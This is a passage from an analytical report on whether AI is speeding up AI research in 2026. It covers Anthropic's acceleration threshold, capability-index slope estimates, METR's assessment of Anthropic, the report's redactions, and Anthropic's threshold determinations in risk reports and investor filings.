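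Anthropic's July 2026 wording also requires that the trend will likely lead to even greater acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues model what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Improvements tend to get harder to find. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, but the staff and computing power devoted to research have also grown about threefold a year. Better models must therefore add enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty.

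Their condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and is assumed to be about 1. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. u is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point. If r is 1, u must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

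Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If AI has since raised research productivity 4-fold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point corresponds to a rise of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but may be getting closer.

That conclusion is fragile. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, r is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If uplift went from 2-fold to 4-fold over the last four points, the recent gain would be 19% per point. But making people 4 times faster increases research effort less than 4-fold, because the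 chips have not sped up. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the average gain would be only about 5% per point, which is too little under either estimate.

### What experts expect

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records on other topics, how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was. This meant effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought the supply of computing power was unlikely to grow much faster, and that any rapid acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after the main training run.

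The forecasters also estimated the chance of acceleration if AI reached various milestones. Assuming AI outperformed people on month-long open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' changed only slightly, to 20.5%. AI beating people on RE-Bench would have changed neither group's estimates much, since many forecasters already expected that by 2027. The expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical, evidently because they saw bottlenecks besides a shortage of capable researchers.

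With so few participants, the medians are only suggestive, and some participants may have understood the question differently. A doubling, which Anthropic's threshold requires, should also be more likely than a tripling. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

Interviews give a better idea of what researchers think the bottlenecks are. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was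 in telling good ideas from bad ones rather than in producing them.

In a study by Field and colleagues, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the balance of opinion could differ among those who declined.

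### The dispute over bottlenecks

The best evidence for a strong bottleneck concerns computing power. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate based on large experiments is right, extra labour is nearly useless without more large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithms for the main training run improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Some improvements therefore help only in bigger training runs. An AI researcher who tested only small models might miss these improvements, and one who found them instantly would still have to wait for the chips to use them.

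Progress may also be fast only where AI can easily check its own work. Even there, gains can be limited. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the easy gains and the parts it cannot improve limit further progress.

Those who expect weak bottlenecks can point to Whitfill and Wu's other estimate, which is based on somewhat better data. Researchers can save computing power by choosing experiments more carefully and by testing ideas on small models. If an experiment a thousandth of the size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand small experiments with the computing power needed for one large one. People already do this, so it does not remove the bottleneck by itself. AI would have to become increasingly better than people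 at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

Companies' behaviour suggests that AI labour is very valuable, even though it uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI does not appear to have given the share itself, and the growth is less impressive if the share started out tiny.

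Judgement is a less convincing bottleneck, because AI is improving at it. In comparisons by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In the theoretical model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. If that share fell from 40% to 10%, the ceiling in the bottleneck formula would rise from 2.5-fold to 10-fold. But the paper's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which is a harder bottleneck to remove because getting more chips takes time and money.

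Measurements at low uplift will not settle the dispute. With a 1.5-fold uplift, algorithmic progress would be 1.22 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 1.27 times as fast if it is 2.58, too small a difference to detect. With a 10-fold uplift, it would be 2.0 or 5.1 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and computing power. They also suggest a cheaper option, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Twice the researchers would give at most 1.4 times the progress in the pessimistic case and 1.5 times in the optimistic one, so managers should also be asked about ten times as many researchers.

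## Measuring the pace of progress and AI's share in it

Estimates based on uplift use how much faster researchers work to guess how much faster AI improves. A company can also measure how fast its models are improving and then work out why. Anthropic's acceleration threshold requires both steps, because it is met only if the pace doubles and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic measures the pace with a capability index, a single number that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks.

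### How a capability index works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models come to score near its maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, avoids this problem by putting benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 benchmarks in the index.

The index assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

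score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Models do not all have to take the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they take overlap enough to link them. Only differences in capability are meaningful, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Suppose three benchmarks each have a steepness of 0.1, and a company's best model improves from 150 to 160.

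| Difficulty of benchmark | Score at 150 | Score at 160 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 98% | 99% |
| 140 | 73% | 88% |
| 155 | 38% | 62% |

Scores on the easiest benchmark hardly rise with the improvement, and a few faulty questions could hide it completely. An index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. Without them, its estimates become least reliable for the newest models, which matter most here.

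### Reading acceleration from the slope

To look for acceleration, an analyst plots each model's index score against its date, picks a break date, and fits one line to the models before that date and another to the models after it. The estimated acceleration is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before.

The ratio can depend heavily on the break date and on individual models. For example, a company's models might score 120 at the start, 132 after 12 months, 138 after 18, 142 after 21 and 152 after 24. A sixth model, released after 27 months, scores 154. For simplicity, the slopes below use only the first and last model in each period, but a real analysis would fit a line to all of them.

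| Break at month | Points per year before | Points per year after, five models | Ratio | Points per year after, six models | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 12.0 | 28.0 | 2.3 | 21.3 | 1.8 |
| 21 | 12.6 | 40.0 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 16.0 | – | – | 8.0 | 0.5 |

With five models, moving the break by three months raises the ratio from 2.3 to 3.2. Adding the sixth model lowers it to 1.9, and if the break is then placed at month 24, the company appears to have slowed by half. The fifth model was unusually good, and three months of data is not enough to tell whether it started a faster trend or was a single jump. If it was a jump, the ratio will move back towards 1 as more models are released.

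Changing the reference models doesn't affect the ratio of the two slopes, because it scales both equally, but changing the assumed shape of the scale does. If ten points near 150 represent a smaller real improvement than ten points near 130, a straight line on the index means real progress is slowing.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the first break

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI, which includes internal benchmarks. In April 2026 it reported a change in the AECI's slope alongside Claude Mythos Preview. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a ratio of 4.3) if it is placed at Claude Opus 4.6. The larger increase depends mostly on Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about six months.

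The smaller figure was already close to the threshold of doubled progress. Cunningham and colleagues equate every 6.5 index points with a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. If that conversion also holds for Anthropic's version of the index, 15.5 points a year corresponds to about 11-fold annual growth in effective compute, and 28.8 points to about 80-fold. In Anthropic's illustration of doubled progress, the growth factor rises from 9 to 81.

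Anthropic did not credit AI with the jump. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from the models of the time, which were less capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic said this was its most direct evidence but also the part it could least support in public, because the details would be useful to competitors. Interviews like these can establish who had an idea, but they are less likely to pick up help spread over hundreds of small tasks, such as debugging that took an hour instead of a day.

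Outsiders doubted that the jump was as large as it looked. According to Todd, outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index, and Anthropic had set its scale slightly too high by using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its reference model. A reader replied that the main outside estimate, by the writer Ramez Naam, had only converted Anthropic's own scores to the public scale. The conversion and the wrong reference model affect how Mythos Preview compares with other companies' models, but they can't explain why Anthropic's own line got steeper.

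Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large, and a company cannot repeat a step like that every few months. Anthropic had also been behind on the index, so it may only have been catching up. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend line, but it belonged to a smaller class of model, so its score was weak evidence that the jump had been temporary.

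Faster AI progress is not by itself evidence of automation, because progress has accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that on three measures, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so Epoch AI could not isolate the cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about a similar acceleration in time horizons, predicts that the pace will fall again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power.

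### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By autumn there were more models to plot, and Anthropic let outsiders examine the data. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked from 12 August to 29 October and did not test the unreleased models itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

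The unreleased models were the most useful part of the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could date each model from when most Anthropic employees got access to it. That date is more useful here than the public release date, because a model can start speeding up research as soon as staff can use it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. Including the internal models makes that argument much less convincing and raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

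| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August risk report | 1.97 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

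Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed. By this estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which change the shape of the scale, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR had other evidence for a doubling, but outsiders can't check most of it.

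The figure of 1.4 for all developers deserves more attention than it has had, and METR offers two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make its later acceleration look larger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would inflate their scores and presumably make Anthropic's own trend the better measure of progress. METR also warns that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, that its models may be overfitted to the benchmarks, and that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

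The estimate also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work. In the title of METR's capability update later that month, Kinniment and colleagues describe abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". A company could double its pace on gradable tasks and still improve slowly at choosing research directions, which would limit how much of the next round of research AI could take over.

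METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, say METR looked for bottlenecks such as computing power and data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says the finding covers the next year. The finding is some evidence against a severe shortage of chips for experiments, which would have ruled out a doubling through faster researchers. But a bottleneck may not appear until AI has sped up everything around it, and Anthropic redacted the details of METR's analysis. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described early signs that it soon might.

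### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that information had been removed. METR published a list of what it saw but could not describe, which included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic withheld this information on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its compliance with the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

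Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a recipe for faster progress would be valuable to a competitor and arguably dangerous to publish. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers who distrust the conclusion can check little beyond the index, which by itself is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to almost a tripling.

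There are some reasons to trust METR anyway. It kept control of its conclusions, it criticised the redactions at the risk of losing future access, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. METR also disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, judging that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold. Apart from the redactions, the review was also limited because midway through the project Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

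### Working out how much is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and other causes add 0.2, so without AI's help the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. If the true acceleration is only 1.3-fold, AI adds 0.24 times the old pace.

The 80% figure did not come from an experiment. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

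Public information suggests that METR worked partly by ruling out other explanations for the speed-up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative and a fairly easy one to measure. This also addresses much of the worry about Mythos Preview, since a single large training run could not explain a year of faster progress. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor.

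METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the speedup in late 2025, which fits what Anthropic's interviews found about Mythos Preview. But on METR's main analysis, the index has risen at roughly twice the old rate ever since. If AI was a minor cause at the start and the main one a year later, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's help grew. That could easily happen, because a new research idea gives a burst of progress and then runs out. Alternatively, the other causes may still be at work and the 80% figure may be too high, or the pace may now be well above twice the old rate, with a single straight line hiding the recent rise.

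The interviews suggest how AI might speed up progress. According to one researcher, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they try far more of them. But more experiments need more chips. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. When researchers become much more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more of that computing power.

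Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. If both inputs grow by the same factor, 55% of the credit goes to labour and 45% to computing power. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI's direct help and 36% for the extra experiments.

Whether the 36% should count as AI's share depends on how "cause" is defined. If AI makes researchers 4 times as productive and the company responds with 4 times the computing power for experiments, the formula implies that algorithmic progress becomes 4 times as fast, an increase of 3 times the original pace.

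- With the AI but without the extra computing power, progress would be 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast. AI alone therefore achieves 1.1 of the increase, or 38%.
- With the extra computing power but without the AI, progress would be 4^0.45 = 1.9 times as fast. Taking the AI away therefore loses 2.1 of the increase, or 71%.
- If the company would never have bought the computing power without the AI, taking the AI away loses all of it.

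The same history can be read as giving 38%, 71% or 100%. The 100% figure is misleading for predicting what happens next, because it leaves out the company's need to keep buying chips. Tadepalli similarly argues that the result favours rules that restrict computing power for research. But the objection relies on an assumption about what a sensible company would do, not on figures for what Anthropic did. Training and paying customers also needed any extra chips used for experiments. The dispute matters less for the threshold than it seems, since 44% would arguably still be a substantial part.

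As a different check, Cotra's essay estimates how productive staff would have to be for AI to have doubled the pace of progress. Cotra reasons much as Greenblatt does, but gives labour and computing power equal weight, and concludes that staff would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Because easy improvements run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra guesses that staff would have to be about 10 times as productive to sustain it for several months. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

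The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak evidence, since staff voted with emoji and METR gave the polls little weight. Converting speed into value at the ratios from METR's survey of technical workers would reduce the 12-fold gain to between 5.6-fold and 8-fold, which is still within the range of 4 to 9. But in April Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly a 40-fold gain. Either that estimate was several times too high, or a 12-fold gain could not have caused most of a doubling and METR's 80% is much too high.

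### Google DeepMind's steady index and OpenAI's records

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

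The two companies could both be right. They may use AI differently, and METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers together is about what one would expect if some had accelerated and others had not. The indexes also differ, and a method whose result can change from 1.9 to 1.1 or 2.9 can't rule out a modest speed-up, even when the trend line looks straight. Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon resembles the one Anthropic gave for Mythos Preview, half a year before METR credited most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Argon at 166 on Epoch AI's public index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This was the closest Gemini had come to the best models since February. If Google DeepMind was catching up at a steady pace, its trend line is weak evidence about whether the leaders were speeding up.

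In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. An interview is much looser evidence than an index, and AI could help a great deal while the pace stays level if improvements are getting harder to find. Anthropic's policy now excludes this case from its threshold. Releases can also come faster while the index stays steady, if each release is a smaller step. Still, a company that calls AI a major cause of its progress should be able to say how much slower that progress would be without AI, and Google DeepMind's October figures do not show this.

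OpenAI's records of delegated work show that agents' success rates rose markedly between March and October. This gives only one rate of improvement, so it can't provide a ratio of slopes. To detect acceleration, OpenAI would need a comparable rate from before AI contributed much, but agents could do little of this work then.

The records raise doubts about extrapolating from indexes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths implied by index scores with those that agents manage inside companies. At 80% success, the lengths implied by the index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because METR bases its task lengths on contractors' times, and people who know the code work much faster. A constant gap would not affect estimates of acceleration. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, and that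 the lengths inside OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the pace of progress on real research work may not have doubled even where the pace on benchmarks has.

### Whether anyone could measure OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Critical level is even harder to establish than a doubling. Its lagging indicator is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Critics object that OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement, has no agreed way to tell when two steps between models are equal, and does not say how many months count as several. Even Epoch AI's estimate for the best-studied component of progress, the efficiency of algorithms for the main training run, is uncertain by a factor of about three. Many recent gains come from later stages of training, which researchers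 measure less well.

The critics also object that the indicator would register too late. Six months at five times the normal pace is two and a half years of normal progress, and OpenAI would presumably have passed through 2-fold, 3-fold and 4-fold speed-ups on the way. If the pace kept rising after it reached 5-fold, even more progress would happen before the company had to halt development.

An index could supply some of the missing definitions. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, twenty weeks of progress is about 6 points, so OpenAI could define a generation as 6 points and the Critical pace as 6 points every four weeks. A fivefold acceleration should also be easier to detect than a doubling. If an estimate of 5 were as sensitive to the method as METR's estimate of 1.9, it would range from 2.9 to 7.6. That whole range is clearly faster than normal progress, though evaluators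 might well disagree about whether the acceleration had reached 5.

The several-month requirement is also reasonable. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index rose at about three times its earlier rate, and Anthropic's fit with a late breakpoint gave a ratio of 4.3. METR used more models and a different breakpoint and got 1.9. A company that halted development whenever one new model implied a very high rate would sometimes halt because of chance or a single large training run. Waiting reduces false alarms, but at five times the normal pace, each extra month of waiting allows five months' worth of normal progress.

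OpenAI could also reply that a lagging indicator is expected to come late, and that earlier warning should come from its High level and from the Critical level's leading indicator, which is an agent better than human research scientists. But OpenAI names no benchmark or procedure for testing the leading indicator, which weakens this reply. An agent that already surpassed the best human scientists would also leave little time to prepare.

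One proposed replacement is to halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading conference. This would be clearer and would probably take effect earlier. But two months is more than 330 working hours, and in May METR considered no measurement above 16 hours reliable. Somebody would first have to build and time tasks about twenty times as long. A lower threshold on an index, such as a doubling sustained for six months, would be easier to adopt because companies already collect the data. It would still need an outside body with access to unreleased models' scores, since public releases alone did not show whether Anthropic had accelerated or had only jumped once.

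## How the threshold decisions of 2026 were reached

Someone at the company has to weigh this evidence and decide whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic did this repeatedly in 2026, and the deciding evidence was different each time. The table lists Anthropic's main statements.

| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic stated it | Conclusion | Evidence that mattered most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | System card for Claude Opus 4.6 | Entry-level researcher threshold not met, but hard to rule out | Survey of 16 staff |
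| April | Assessment of Claude Mythos Preview | Acceleration threshold not met | Interviews about the causes of recent advances |
| August | Risk report | Not met, because research was faster "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Indicators of the pace of research |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | "may imminently meet" the threshold | – |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Judgement about one model |
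| 10 November | Prospectus, amended again | Met | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

### February and April

Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's tests, so the company relied mainly on its staff survey to conclude that the model had not met the entry-level researcher threshold. METR later agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think Anthropic's evidence adequately supported that conclusion.

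Nearly three weeks after that decision, Anthropic dropped the threshold. It wrote in the post announcing its new policy that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had hoped that when a model crossed such a level, other companies and governments would see a reason to act too. When it was unsure whether a model had done so, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty about the danger left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

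Anthropic applied the remaining threshold, on acceleration, to Claude Mythos Preview in April. The company's capability index was rising between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date chosen as the start of the faster growth. That pace alone could have justified finding that the threshold was met, but the decision depended mostly on whether AI had caused the speed-up. In interviews, the people behind the recent advances said that AI had not helped them significantly. The March 2025 wording had no test of cause, so under it these interviews would have been irrelevant, and Anthropic would have had to argue instead that one large jump was not a trend.

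### The August risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models the company had by 15 July, including the unreleased Model 2. According to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems.

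Anthropic had to judge whether its models could replace all of its research staff and whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Model 2's CoBench score was 22 points below the minimum for a full substitute, which made the first fairly easy to rule out. On the second, Anthropic's argument had changed since April. It was still fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but it now called its models a "key factor" in the faster trend continuing. Having conceded much of the point about cause, it relied on the size of the acceleration, which it estimated from leading indicators to be less than twofold.

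Model 2 also exposed a weakness in using a general capability index for this purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary on the report that the model scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, which is about a month of progress. It scored 12.5 points higher on CoBench, which is much closer to the work of Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out general skills that the index measures because it intended the model only for internal use. If developers start to build models for their own research, a general index could miss some of the progress that matters most for the next model.

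### What METR found in the private version

METR read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic sounded much less sure. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, as Brinsa reports, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

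In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

A rough calculation shows that these positions are compatible. If the uncertainty in the figure of 1.97 was about as large as in METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true figure was at least 2 would be about 46%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and the best guess was really 1.8, the chance would be about 25%. At either probability, the crossing is plausible but less likely than not.

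The public wording was therefore accurate as a best guess but left out a substantial chance that the guess was wrong. Anthropic's earlier policies would have required it to act as though it had crossed the threshold if there was a one-in-four chance that it had. In August 2026, Anthropic could find that the threshold had not been met despite similar doubt.

METR could agree that the risk was low because crossing this threshold is not itself a catastrophe. According to thezvi, Anthropic described the threshold in the report as a "potential early warning". Anthropic most fears compounding progress, in which effective compute grows by a factor of 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year.

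How early the warning would come depends on the normal rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's 2026 illustration, a factor of 10³ is a little over three years of progress, and a company would double its pace well before reaching that factor. If it grows 35-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated in 2025, two normal years give a factor of 1,225, so a company that had doubled its pace would already be in the range Anthropic fears. It is therefore unclear from Anthropic's estimates whether the threshold would leave much time to prepare.

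### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before. In the November version, it also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

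Eight days later, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Between the two filings, METR had published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, but it is unclear whether this prompted the change.

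Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the most important determination under the policy seems to have first appeared in a document for investors. A company writing a prospectus has different incentives from one writing a system card. Investors may sue a company that leaves out a serious risk it knew about, but they have little reason to sue over an unnecessary warning. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have preferred to disclose the determination early, even if its researchers were still unsure. The company said it was still assessing the underlying data. It filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later.

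The day before the determination, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the card covers only that model, while the filing covers the company's whole series of models, including unfinished ones. The policy also allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

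Suppose a company's index used to rise by 15.5 points a year, so a doubled pace is 31 points a year. Over the past year, up to and including its newest model, the index gained 29 points. Based on early results from models still in training, the company expects a gain of 36 points over the next year. The observed pace is 1.9 times the old one, and the expected pace is 2.3 times. The company could therefore report on the same day, without contradiction, that its newest model does not complete a doubling and that the company meets the threshold, provided AI is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely.

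The other way to reach the threshold is easier to judge for a single model. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of its research scientists and engineers. The 10 November determination does not imply that any Claude model could replace them all.

Anthropic had a good reason to act on a forecast. A benchmark trend reflects how fast research was going when the company built the models being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from such lagging indicators. If it had waited for a full year of data that clearly showed a doubling, the acceleration might have gone much further.

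But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because they haven't seen it. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not identify the future models, state how much acceleration it expected or give a date. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. In August, METR could at least test Anthropic's claim against figures in the private report. The November claim is so general that almost no result in 2027 would prove it wrong.

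### Whether Anthropic had already crossed it

Four days before Anthropic's determination, Cotra argued that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the policy as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. METR's assessment that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, seems to meet both conditions.

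The argument is strong if one accepts METR's central estimates, but "about twice" covers a wide range, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3. The baseline is also slightly different, because METR used the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025 rather than the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace was 10% above that average, an acceleration of 1.9 relative to the average is about 1.7 relative to the fastest pace.

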